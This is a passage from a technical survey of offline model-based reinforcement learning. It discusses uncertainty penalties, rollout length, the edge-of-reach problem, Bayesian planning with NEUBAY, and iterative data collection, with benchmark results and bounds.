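They also proved a better guarantee for this algorithm. The older bounds add up the model's L1 error over the steps of the rollout, and so grow with the horizon. Wang and colleagues track the variance of the value at each step. These variances, added over a whole trajectory, come to roughly the variance of the total reward, however many steps there are. For K recorded trajectories, the loss against a rival is at most a constant times

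√(C × Var × log(N/δ) / K) + C × log(N/δ) / K

where C measures how well the data cover the rival and Var is the variance of the rival's total reward. The length of the trajectories does not appear at all. With C = 10, a million candidate models, δ = 0.05 and the largest possible variance of 0.25, about 4,200 trajectories bring the first term down to 0.1, ignoring the constant. That number is the same for episodes of 100 steps and of 10,000. If the system and the rival are both deterministic, the first term vanishes and the loss falls in proportion to 1/K.

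The result assumes that the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and 1, so a loss of 0.1 is a tenth of the maximum. It also assumes that the dynamics are the same at every step, so a long trajectory supplies more evidence about them than a short one, and that the true dynamics are among the candidates. Wang and colleagues measure coverage against the recorded data, and they note that their proof does not carry over to Uehara and Sun's definition, which uses the distribution of a fixed behaviour policy. As an example of data that satisfy their condition, they give a finite problem in which the behaviour policy visits every state-action pair at every step with some minimum probability. Such a log covers every policy, so Batch would have a finite coverage ratio on it too.

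Realizability, which requires the true model to be among the candidates, is the assumption most likely to fail in a real project, and when it fails, more data can make the method worse. Suppose the only candidates are two incorrect models, the one that gives the ledge 99% and the one that is right about the jump but slightly wrong about "safe". With little data, the rule keeps both. The worst prediction for jumping is 0.9 and the worst for playing safe is 81.9, so the robot plays safe. But the first model fits the log better, by an average of 0.00053 per transition. After about 28,000 transitions the total difference exceeds 14.8, so the rule discards the second model and the robot jumps into the pit.

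It is also computationally infeasible to list all the neural networks that fit a log nearly as well as the best one, let alone plan against the worst of them. Uehara and Sun suggest drawing one model at a time from a posterior distribution, improving the policy a little inside it, and repeating. That removes the explicit pessimism, but the guarantee then holds only on average over the prior. Other methods approximate the worst case. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) optimises directly against unfavourable dynamics. Its method beat PMDB, an earlier method that targets a low percentile of the plausible outcomes, on 11 of 18 D4RL datasets.

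### What the penalties achieved

In practice, the two founding algorithms, MOReL and MOPO, replace the guaranteed bound on model error with an estimate from an ensemble of networks. MOReL trains four networks and marks a state-action pair as unknown when the largest distance between any two of their predictions passes a threshold. In MOPO, each network predicts a Gaussian distribution, and the error estimate u is the largest spread that any of them predicts. The user chooses MOReL's threshold and MOPO's penalty weight λ.

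Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated robots with five kinds of data each. It had the best score in 12 of the 20 combinations, against 5 for the next-best method. On three of the robots, the data came from a policy with a return of about 1,000, and MOReL's policy had returns between 3,600 and 3,750. So a pessimistic planner can do much better than the behaviour policy by recombining what the data contain, but the data still limit its performance. On the four-legged "ant", MOReL's return was 1,001 with data from an untrained policy, compared with 3,663 with data from the better policy.

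In the test where unpenalised planning could collapse during training, MOReL's edited model never predicted a return far above the real one. This agrees with the theoretical guarantee, although the tests met none of the conditions required for its proof.

Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, an algorithm that trains a policy on short model rollouts starting from recorded states and has no penalty. MOPO scored higher on 11 of the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, with an average of 36.7 against 23.5. On halfcheetah medium-expert, MOPO scored 63.3 and MBPO 9.7. On hopper medium-expert, MBPO scored 56.0 and MOPO 23.7, while copying the recorded actions scored 111.9. MOPO is guaranteed roughly the behaviour policy's return under certain conditions, and it fell far below that return on the hopper dataset, so some condition must have failed. Scores also varied a great deal between runs, with standard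 deviations of 38.0 for MOPO's 63.3 and 34.5 for MBPO's 56.0.

A second set of tests isolated the effect of the penalty. Two tasks used familiar data, and the other two required behaviour the data did not show. In halfcheetah-jump, the data come from learning to run, and the new reward is for running while jumping high. In ant-angle, the data come from running straight ahead, and the new goal lies 30 degrees to the side. The table gives average returns.

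| Penalty | halfcheetah medium-replay | walker2d medium-replay | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| True model error | 6,984 | not tested | 3,819 | not tested |

On the halfcheetah data, the penalty left the average return unchanged but cut the standard deviation from 429 to 35. On the two new tasks, MOPO succeeded with the penalty and failed without it. On one of them, its return of 4,017 was more than twice that of the best recorded trajectory, 1,809. The ant also learned to run at 45 degrees, but not at 60 or 90.

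Scores have risen a lot since then. The averages below, taken over the three bodies, use figures from a 2026 comparison by Ni and colleagues, which covers the same twelve kinds of dataset. CQL and EDAC are conservative methods that don't use a model. VIPO, from 2025, has the highest average of the methods listed in the comparison.

| Method | Random | Medium-replay | Medium | Medium-expert | All |
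|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 14.0 | 69.5 | 62.8 | 100.3 | 61.6 |
| EDAC | 23.4 | 83.1 | 86.7 | 110.6 | 76.0 |
| MOPO | 25.9 | 87.1 | 73.3 | 95.1 | 70.3 |
| VIPO | 32.0 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 113.6 | 83.6 |

MOPO's average is almost double its score in the original paper. The algorithm has not changed, so the gain probably comes from newer versions of the datasets and better settings, and small differences between scores may not reflect progress. The column for random data is more informative. After five years of work, methods trained on data from a half-trained policy score within a few points of an expert, while those trained on data from an untrained policy still reach about a third of an expert's score.

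Progress has been smaller on harder benchmarks. The best model-based method averaged 28.1 on six datasets with a simulated robot hand. On six datasets in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, the best averaged 64.9.

Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to their own method, which normally has none, and varied its weight. On the twelve locomotion datasets, the average score was 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 at a weight of 0.2, and 57.4 at a weight of 5. The flat average hides large effects in both directions. On hopper medium, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In the mazes, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0.

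Some newer methods filter the model's predictions as well as penalising them. MoReBRAC, from Agand and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Static Datasets*, discards any imagined transition that fails one of several uncertainty tests. It averaged 23.0 on random data, against 18.7 for the model-free method it builds on, but scored slightly lower on expert data, with 102.4 against 106.1. The gain on random data is weaker evidence than it looks, because Agand and Chen trained the dynamics model on all the D4RL data, including expert trajectories that an engineer with only the random log would not have. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different type of dynamics model and derives the penalty from the energy that the model assigns to a prediction. It reports higher scores than MOPO and three later model-based methods.

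### How well the penalty measures the error

Both guarantees depend on an error estimate that never falls below the true error. No one has such an estimate for a neural network. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs "lacks theoretical guarantees".

The theory's penalty would be useless on most robots. When the system and the model are deterministic, total variation gives every wrong prediction the maximum error of 1, so a correct u would be 1 almost everywhere, and with λ = 99 the penalty would outweigh every reward. Yu and colleagues describe a version based on the Wasserstein distance, but it needs a limit on how fast the real value changes from one state to the next, which they note is generally impossible to verify. So λ has to be tuned, and u becomes a heuristic.

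The two common heuristics measure different things. The spread that a network predicts reflects how random the outcome looks in the data. A fair coin logged ten thousand times has a large spread and no model error, yet MOPO penalises it. Disagreement between networks reflects how much the fit depends on the random start of training. This disagreement tends to be small for the coin and large where data are scarce. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), an earlier version of the ANYmal paper, separates the two and penalises only the disagreement.

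Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the networks share. In the example of the collapsing ledge, every deterministic network predicts a solid ledge, so the penalty is zero and the robot climbs up.

*COMBO* (2021) found that the predicted spread MOPO uses to estimate model error tracked the true error poorly on halfcheetah-jump and ant-angle. COMBO therefore drops the estimate and trains a value function that is conservative about model-generated data. Yet MOPO's penalty had made the planner succeed on these same tasks, and on halfcheetah-jump it did as well as a penalty based on the true error. A penalty can measure error badly at most points and still work, provided it is large where a planner would exploit the model. Dropping the estimate did not improve results overall either, since *COMBO* averages 66.8 in the 2026 comparison, below MOPO's 70.3.

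A more recent test, in Khan and Šiljak's *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), is less reassuring. They trained three predictors on compressed camera images for the task of pushing a T-shaped block, and checked them against the block's true position in the simulator. One step ahead, disagreement among the predictors ranked the errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56. Over a rollout in which the predictors took their own predictions as input, the correlation fell close to zero. This result matters most for offline planning, because planners apply their penalties along such rollouts.

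Khan and Šiljak cite work by Berger and colleagues that suggests a reason. In some models that predict in a compressed space, long rollouts drift back towards regions that resemble the training data. The networks agree in those regions, even though the rollout is moving further from what the real system would do.

Khan and Šiljak then changed the environment. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's position grew 2.8-fold, while disagreement among the ensemble's members fell by a quarter. A change of lighting, which does not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The predictors received the pusher's velocity as an input and made little use of how the block had responded, so nothing they used could reveal that the floor had changed. Khan and Šiljak think a more varied ensemble would not help, because all its members would miss the same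 evidence.

The experiment used only one task and three networks, each trained for about a twentieth as many steps as the published model. The guarantees of MOReL and MOPO also do not cover a floor that changes after the data are logged, because they assume that the policy will run on the system that produced the data. Anyone deploying a policy still faces the risk of such a change.

Other signals may do better. When Agand and Chen removed MoReBRAC's test of whether an imagined state and action resemble the recorded ones, performance fell by 61%, compared with 6% when they removed the test closest to ensemble disagreement. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance of penalty methods to inaccurate uncertainty estimates. It builds uncertainty about the dynamics into the planning objective instead of penalising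 each state-action pair separately. In Khan and Šiljak's tests, the signal that did react to the slippery floor was the gap between the predicted and observed next image, which doubled. A controller can monitor that gap while the robot runs, but can measure it only after the robot has acted.

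## Choosing how far to roll the model forward

Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement among models hardly tracks their error once the models run on their own predictions. A planner can avoid part of this problem by keeping its rollouts short, so that the model predicts only k steps and a learned value estimate replaces all later rewards (bootstrapping). *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) explains that short rollouts rely on the value estimate, whose biases accumulate over a long task, while long rollouts let the model's errors accumulate.

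### Starting from recorded states

Many earlier methods began each imagined rollout where the real task begins. To learn how to act at step 900, the policy first had to get there through 900 predictions. Janner, Fu and colleagues, in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), removed this link between the length of the task and the length of the rollout. Their algorithm, MBPO (model-based policy optimization), repeats four steps:

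1. Fit an ensemble of seven networks to the transitions recorded so far.
2. Take a step in the real system with the current policy and record it.
3. Draw recorded states at random, run the current policy in the model for k steps from each, and store the predicted transitions.
4. Improve the policy and its value estimate on the stored predictions.

The recorded states come from every stage of the task, so short rollouts started from them can cover all of it. Even k = 1 adds information, because a record contains the outcome of the action that was taken in a state, and a one-step rollout predicts the outcome of the action the current policy would take there.

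The value estimate Q(s, a) is the return that the learner expects after taking action a in state s. Each transition, real or predicted, moves it towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take in it.

On a simulated four-legged body, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to perform as well as a standard model-free algorithm did after 3 million. On the one-legged hopper, the best schedule raised the rollout length k from 1 to 15 during training, but a fixed k of 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave a worse policy even though the model was still accurate enough at that length, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. To check for model exploitation, Janner and colleagues compared the policy's return in the hopper model with its real return, and the two tracked each other closely. Across all the bodies, the model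 tended to underestimate the real return. However, MBPO kept collecting real data throughout training, which is impossible with a fixed log.

### The length that the bound implies

Janner and colleagues also proved a bound on the return. With two of its terms combined, it is:

J(π) ≥ J_k(π) − 2r_max × [ γ^k ε_π/(1−γ)² + k ε_m/(1−γ) ]

J_k(π) is the return estimated from branched rollouts of k steps. No reward exceeds r_max in absolute value. ε_π is the largest total variation distance, at any state, between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the policy that collected the data. ε_m is the model's average total variation error at the states and actions that the new policy visits.

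The ε_π term is the cost of starting from the old policy's states, and it shrinks as k grows. The ε_m term is the cost of using the model, and it grows with k. Going from k steps to k + 1 lowers the first cost by γ^k ε_π/(1−γ) and raises the second by ε_m/(1−γ). An extra step therefore pays as long as γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best lengths are:

| Model error ε_m | 0.1 or more | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
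|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rollout length | 0 | 11 | 69 | 230 |

The bound helps compare rollout lengths but is too loose to guarantee anything useful about the return. At ε_m = 0.05 and k = 69, it allows a shortfall of about 1,690 on a task where returns lie between −100 and 100.

The bound also depends on the model's error under the new policy, but the data come from the old one. Janner and colleagues first replaced ε_m with the error on the data plus 2ε_π, a worst-case allowance for the difference between the policies. Each extra step then adds at least 2ε_π to the bound and removes at most ε_π, so the best rollout length is always zero, which means not using the model at all.

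They then trained a model on one policy's data and measured its error on the policies that came later in training. The error rose as the policies moved away from the original, but more slowly when the model had more data. If the error on the data is 0.02 and rises by 0.3 for each unit of ε_π, then at ε_π = 0.1 the error is 0.05, and the best rollout length is 69 steps.

This measurement requires running the new policies in the real system. An engineer with only offline data could get a rough idea of the growth by fitting a model to one policy's data and testing it on another's, but only if the log contains data from several behaviour policies.

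### Letting the length vary

Models are more accurate in some states than others, and a single length for the whole task does not account for this. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, chose the length separately for each state. Their method, AdaMVE, uses the model to improve the value estimate by training it towards the sum of the predicted rewards over h steps and the discounted value of the last state.

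To choose h, AdaMVE learns a second function that predicts how much error the model will accumulate over the next h steps from a given state. For each recorded transition, it measures the distance between the predicted and real next states. It treats that distance as a reward and learns its discounted sum the same way it learns values. Xiao and colleagues prove that the error in an h-step value is at most a constant times this sum. The constant depends on how steeply values change between states, which is unknown, so they don't set a fixed limit on the error. They average the value estimates for all lengths from 0 to a maximum, with weights proportional to exp(−error/τ), where error is the learned error for that length and τ is a setting that the user chooses.

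With τ = 0.01 and at most five steps, the six rollout lengths from zero to five get equal weight if the model is perfect, so the average length is 2.5. A model error of 0.001 per step lowers the average to 2.2, and an error of 0.01 per step lowers it to 0.57.

In one test, an agent searched for a goal in a grid of four rooms, using a model that was exact in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. With rollouts fixed at five steps, learning diverged. AdaMVE learned to use almost no rollout in the fourth room and reached good performance faster than a method with no model. It did less well when the model was still learning, because the error function could not adapt fast enough. In that case, Xiao and colleagues had to train the model only on the half of each batch with the smallest estimated errors.

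In offline work the model stays fixed once it is fitted, so there is time to fit the error function to the model's errors. But the error function can be trained only on recorded transitions. If the log has none from the fourth room, the error estimate for that room is a guess.

Other rules stop a rollout when a measure of the model's uncertainty, usually the disagreement in an ensemble, gets too high. Ni and colleagues compare five such rules with their own method, NEUBAY. M2AC, MACURA and Infoprop are for agents that collect new data, while MOPP and TATU, like NEUBAY, work from a fixed log.

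| Method | Level of uncertainty that stops a rollout | Longest rollout |
|---|---|---|
| M2AC | the top quarter of the current batch | 10 steps |
| MACURA | the 95th percentile of the batch's first predictions | 10 |
| Infoprop | as MACURA, with a second limit on the accumulated total | about 50 |
| MOPP | the 85th percentile in the log | 16 |
| TATU | half the highest value in the log | 5 |
| NEUBAY | the highest value in the log | end of the episode |

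Zymla and colleagues use a similar rule while fitting the model. They stop a training rollout when it reaches the threshold and compute the loss only on the steps up to that point. They set the threshold for each dataset from the model's uncertainty a chosen number of steps ahead, measured at the end of a warm-up period.

Apart from NEUBAY, the methods that train a policy this way also cap rollout length, usually at 16 steps or fewer. The caps make sense if a short rollout is the cautious choice, which depends on the value estimate at the cut-off.

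### States whose values nothing corrects

A planner that ignores everything after the cut-off can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a task with episodes of H + 3 steps and a learner that counts only the first H rewards. The learner chooses an action with immediate rewards and misses a larger payoff after the cut-off. The loss has no upper limit because that payoff can be of any size.

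Bootstrapping is meant to prevent this, but it can also fail, as the safe/jump robot shows. Suppose the log contains only safe steps, the model is exactly right, even about the pit, and k = 1. Every rollout starts on the platform and lasts one step, so the pit appears in the stored predictions only as the state that follows a jump. The learner uses the pit's value to update the value of jumping, but it never updates the pit's value, because that would require a transition that starts in the pit. If the network's initial value for the pit is 100, the estimated value of jumping is 0.9 + 99 = 99.9, and the robot jumps.

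With k = 2, some rollouts take a step from inside the pit. They earn 0 and stay there, so each update multiplies the pit's value by 0.99. Once that value is close to zero, the robot acts safely.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the pit in the one-step case an **edge-of-reach** state, meaning a state that some policy can reach on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach earlier. The learner uses this state's value to update the states before it, and those to update others, so errors in the value spread backwards. The policy makes these errors worse by choosing the actions that lead to the most overestimated values.

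The overestimates can also compound, because one network produces all the values. Suppose the network always puts the value of an edge-of-reach state 5% above that of the state before it. With γ = 0.99, each round of updates multiplies both values by about 1.04, so after 500 rounds they are more than 100 million times larger.

An agent that collects new data has some protection. If it heads for an overvalued state, it soon reaches that state in the real system, and the state joins the pool of starting points for rollouts. An agent with a fixed log lacks this protection because its pool never changes.

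Sims and colleagues tested the explanation in a simple world where the agent moves on a plane and its next position is its current one plus the action. They gave the learner the exact dynamics and cut rollouts at 10 steps in a 30-step task. The return rose at first, but after about 25 rounds of training the policy began to move toward positions with inflated values. By the end, it moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge of its reach, regardless of reward. They then repeated the run with correct values supplied only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states the learner used, and this solved the problem completely.

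### Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics

If model error is the only problem with offline planning, a perfect model should fix it. Sims and colleagues tested this on nine D4RL datasets by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics. They changed nothing else, so rollouts stayed short. The true dynamics have no model uncertainty, so a penalty on it is zero everywhere. All methods that rely on such a penalty therefore become the same algorithm, and one set of runs tests all of them.

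The table lists scores for MOBILE, a 2023 method that penalises disagreement among the models about the value of the next state, and for RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning), the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| halfcheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
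| halfcheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

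With perfect dynamics, the penalty method's score fell below 20 on five of the nine datasets and dropped by more than a fifth on two others. It did not drop much on the remaining two, both halfcheetah datasets.

RAVL applies pessimism to the value estimate instead of the model. It trains several value networks, usually ten, from different random starting points. Each update uses the lowest of their estimates as the value of the next state. The estimates are similar for states whose values training has corrected, but they tend to differ at edge-of-reach states, so the lowest estimate there is low. In the plane world, the estimates differed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere.

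EDAC, the model-free method, already used the same rule on recorded data, where its effect is harsher. Every recorded action comes from the behaviour policy, so the value networks disagree whenever the new policy acts differently, and the rule penalises most of these departures. RAVL's predicted transitions include the new policy's own actions, so only states at the edge remain uncorrected, and the policy can move further from the recorded behaviour.

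With a learned model, RAVL averages 77.3 over the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, against 80.0 for MOBILE and 76.0 for EDAC. It used one-step rollouts on six of these datasets and five-step rollouts on the other six. Sims and colleagues retuned one of RAVL's settings for the tests with true dynamics. The penalty methods had no equivalent setting to tune, because their penalty is zero under the true dynamics and changing its weight has no effect.

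### How much to blame on the model

Sims and colleagues conclude that the edge-of-reach problem, not model error, is the main source of trouble on D4RL. Their best evidence is the size of the inflated value estimates, which passed 10¹⁰ without any safeguard. With γ = 0.99, values that large would require the model to predict rewards of about 10⁸ at every step. On the three datasets they checked, the learned models predicted rewards between 2 and 5 per step, no higher than the true ones.

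They suggest that the older penalties work partly by accident, since model uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also lie. MOPO's penalty did rise with the disagreement among RAVL's value networks, but the correlations were only 0.27, 0.43 and 0.49 on the three datasets they tested. Still, this would help explain how MOPO's penalty could work despite tracking the model's error poorly.

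It also suggests why MOReL could plan up to 500 steps ahead, as Ni and colleagues note, while MOPO usually stopped after one to five. MOReL sends any rollout that leaves the known region to HALT, so the learner needs no value estimates for the unknown states beyond it. MOPO instead subtracts its penalty from the reward and then bootstraps from a value estimate.

The experiment does not show that model error is harmless in general. Sims and colleagues kept the rollouts short even when the dynamics were exact, but anyone with exact dynamics could run them to the end of the episode, where no bootstrapping is necessary. The failure therefore comes from combining short rollouts with an uncorrected value estimate. Sims and colleagues also say that models of the main benchmark tasks are very accurate, and that elsewhere model errors and value errors may occur together. On a benchmark with camera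 images, they got better results from RAVL when they also kept a penalty on model disagreement. In the original safe/jump example, the robot jumps because the model predicts the wrong landing place, and a correct value estimate cannot fix that prediction.

The result means that a gain from an uncertainty penalty is not good evidence that model error was the problem. A more accurate model can also lower the score of a method tuned around a less accurate one. On walker2d medium-expert, Sims and colleagues moved the dynamics gradually from the learned model to the true one, and MOPO failed as the model improved.

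### Planning for the average plausible model

NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", uses long rollouts and applies no pessimism penalty. It treats its 100 networks as a sample of the models that might be true and trains a policy to earn the highest average return across them, whereas pessimistic methods plan for the worst model that fits the data.

Ni and colleagues' two-armed slot machine shows what this can gain. The log covers only the first arm. Under a heavy penalty, the agent pulls that arm all 100 times and earns about 50. Networks fitted to this log disagree roughly ten times as much about the second arm as about the first.

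Suppose the second arm's chance of paying out is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Its average is 0.5, so a policy that can't remember past pulls has no reason to prefer either arm, and it also earns about 50. A policy with memory can earn 60.2, averaged over all the possible machines, by pulling the second arm ten times and keeping it only if it pays out at least six times. An agent that knew the better arm from the start would average 62.5.

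| Second arm's true chance of paying out | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy penalty | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ten trial pulls, then choose | 45 | 46 | 47.1 | 50 | 67.3 | 89.9 | 100 |

The trial loses at most 5 and can gain up to 50. Similarly, Ni and colleagues' trained agents earned slightly lower returns than the penalised agent when the second arm was worse and much higher returns when it was better.

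The example also shows why NEUBAY keeps the same model for a whole rollout instead of picking a new one from the ensemble at each step, as MBPO does. If the payout chance changed with every pull, the results of ten trial pulls wouldn't help predict the eleventh, and the policy would never learn to experiment. With one model per rollout, the odds stay fixed within each imagined episode, so the policy can learn to find out which machine it is playing. NEUBAY's policy is a recurrent network that can take in the whole episode's history, up to 1,000 steps.

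When planning for the average, Ni and colleagues' bound on the loss depends on how well the data cover the learned policy, not just the best one. Ross and Bagnell's bound has the same dependence, which pessimism had removed. Ni and colleagues use a milder measure of coverage. It divides the models' average squared error on the states and actions the policy visits by their average squared error on the data, so it can be finite even when the data contain no examples of an action.

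Suppose 90% of the belief is on a model with an error of 0.1 everywhere. The other 10% is on a model that fits the data perfectly but is entirely wrong about a jump, where the policy spends 1% of its time. The ratio is then 1.1. If more data reduces the first model's error to 0.01, the ratio rises to 12, and at 0.001 it is about 1,100. A longer log without jumps therefore never gives a guarantee about jumping.

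### Long rollouts with a late cut-off

NEUBAY has no penalty to control overestimated values, so it uses long rollouts instead. The update weights the value at the end of an H-step rollout by γ^H. At γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 at the cut-off adds 95 to the starting state's value with a 5-step rollout, 53 with 64 steps, 7.6 with 256 and 0.6 with 512.

Model error can build up over longer rollouts, so NEUBAY stops a rollout when model disagreement exceeds the largest value in the logged data. Layer normalisation keeps the predictions from exploding before then. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, and each task's longest rollout was between 256 and 1,000 steps.

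Ni and colleagues then lowered the threshold so that a given share of the recorded state-action pairs would exceed it. They used the same three bodies in D4RL and NeoRL, a benchmark whose data cover a narrower range of behaviour. The rows for the robot hand and the mazes leave out tasks where the method scored zero.

| Share of recorded pairs above the threshold | None | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
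| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| Mazes (4) | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

If 10% of the pairs exceed the threshold and each step is like an independent draw from the log, even a rollout that stays within the recorded behaviour lasts only about ten steps on average. At that setting, the score fell to 5 or less on 16 datasets. In the failed runs, the estimated values were far above the returns the policies earned, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts.

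The drop from 80.1 to 22.5 is not a fair test of short rollouts in general, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the latest cut-off and the method has no other defence against overestimation. RAVL averages 77.3 on the same twelve datasets with rollouts of one to five steps. Short rollouts can work well with a pessimistic value estimate, which long rollouts can do without if the model stays accurate.

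The scores also don't show that experimenting during the task matters much for locomotion. Ni and colleagues also trained a policy without memory, which averaged 75.8 on the D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 80.1 for the policy with memory. On NeoRL, the policy without memory did slightly better. In the mazes, however, the score was 43.2 with memory and 1.3 without.

### What each kind of data favours

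The averages below compare NEUBAY with two pessimistic methods, VIPO and RAVL, over the three D4RL bodies.

| Method | Random | Medium-replay | Medium | Medium-expert | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEUBAY | 31.9 | 94.0 | 79.7 | 115.0 | 80.1 |
| VIPO | 32.0 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 113.6 | 83.6 |
| RAVL | 27.6 | 87.0 | 85.2 | 109.2 | 77.3 |

**Poor data**, such as records of an untrained policy, should suit planning for the average, since they contain little good behaviour that pessimism could preserve. The measured advantage is smaller than the slot machine example suggests, as NEUBAY only matches VIPO on the random data. It has the best score on the walker2d random data, 34.1 against 27.9 for the next best, but its hopper score of 24.5 has a standard deviation of 28.5. The evidence against strong pessimism is clearer, since NEUBAY's score dropped sharply on six of eight poor datasets when Ni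 and colleagues added heavy penalties.

**Mixed data**, collected by policies of different quality, suit long rollouts with little or no penalty. Ni and colleagues identify seven datasets of middling quality with moderately broad coverage. NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of them and failed on none.

Pessimism works better on narrow data from one reasonably competent policy. NEUBAY was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 such datasets. Most of its deficit on the D4RL medium data comes from the hopper. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY there nearly doubled its score and brought it close to the best method's 110.8. On NeoRL it averaged 64.7, against 73.3 for VIPO.

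The hardest case is the four-legged robot in a maze, where NEUBAY averaged 28.8 over the six datasets, against 64.9 for LEQ, the best model-based method. Ni and colleagues attribute NEUBAY's low score to narrow data, contacts that are hard to model, and rewards too rare to guide exploration. Penalising model disagreement made their results worse. LEQ is also pessimistic, but like RAVL it builds this into the value estimate. So when the data is narrow and the model is poor, a cautious value estimate may work better than a penalty on disagreement.

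These comparisons share a weakness for offline use. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per dataset by measuring the policy's return in the real environment, and the competing methods were also tuned using real returns. The gap between methods may be different for an engineer who can't test policies there.

The harm a mistake can do matters as much as the kind of data, and Ni and colleagues suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical. Both considerations favour a penalty in the ANYmal project, because its hour of logs comes from a single good controller and contains no falls, and a fall can damage the robot.

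## Collecting new data with the learned policy

Penalties and cautious value estimates make good use of a fixed log, but they can't show whether an untried action would have worked. Some projects allow a few more runs on the real system. If the learned policy chooses the actions in those runs, it tends to reach states where the model overestimates its performance, and the new data record what actually happens there.

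Control engineers have long done this informally. They fit a model, design a controller, try it, and collect more data if it performs badly. Ross and Bagnell turned this practice into an algorithm with a guarantee that holds even when no candidate model is right. They adapted it from DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) developed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* for learners that copy an expert. Such a learner soon reaches states that the expert's demonstrations don't contain, so DAgger lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each state, and retrains on the answers. When the learner is fitting a dynamics model, the right answer is the next state observed on the real system.

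### The procedure

Ross and Bagnell's version needs an exploration distribution ν, which can be the same distribution that Batch learns from.

1. Start with some model, such as the one Batch fits, and plan in it to get a policy.
2. Collect a batch of transitions from the real system. Draw half of them from ν. For the other half, run the current policy from the usual starting state, stop with probability 1 − γ at each step, and record the last transition.
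3. Add the batch to everything collected so far and refit the model to all of it.
4. Plan in the new model to get the next policy, and go back to step 2.

Random stopping makes each recorded transition a draw from the policy's state-action distribution d^π. This wastes most of the data, because a run at γ = 0.99 lasts 100 steps on average but supplies only one transition. Keeping every step of the run gives the same distribution on average, though the steps are no longer independent.

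After N rounds, the guarantee covers the best of the N policies, but finding that policy requires measuring their returns. The guarantee also covers a mixture that picks one of the N at random before each run and follows it for the whole run. Ross and Bagnell found that the last policy often does equally well, but they could guarantee this only if the policies' state-action distributions converge.

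Half the data is drawn from ν to cover actions that the model underrates. The policy avoids these actions, so data from its own runs can't reveal the error. Earlier methods used an expert's demonstrations only in the first round, so the demonstrations could have little influence on the fit as later data accumulated. Ross and Bagnell call the even balance crucial when no model in the class is correct.

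### Theorem 4.1

The proof treats model fitting as **online learning**, in which a learner chooses a model before each round's data arrive and is then scored by that model's error on them. The learner's average regret is its average error per round minus that of the best single model in hindsight. A learner is **no-regret** if its average regret shrinks to zero or below as the number of rounds grows, whatever data arrive.

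Here the new data depend on the model, because the model determines the policy that collects them. In terms of rewards, the theorem is:

J(π_best) ≥ J(π_mix) ≥ J(π′) − ε_plan − c(π′) × γR/(1−γ)² × (ε_class + ε_regret)

Here π_mix is the mixture policy, π_best is the best single policy, and π′ is any comparison policy. The planning error ε_plan is now an average over the rounds. ε_class is the L1 error of the best single model in the class, averaged over the data from all rounds, and ε_regret is the learner's average regret. Versions of the bound also hold with the KL divergence or a classification loss in place of the L1 error.

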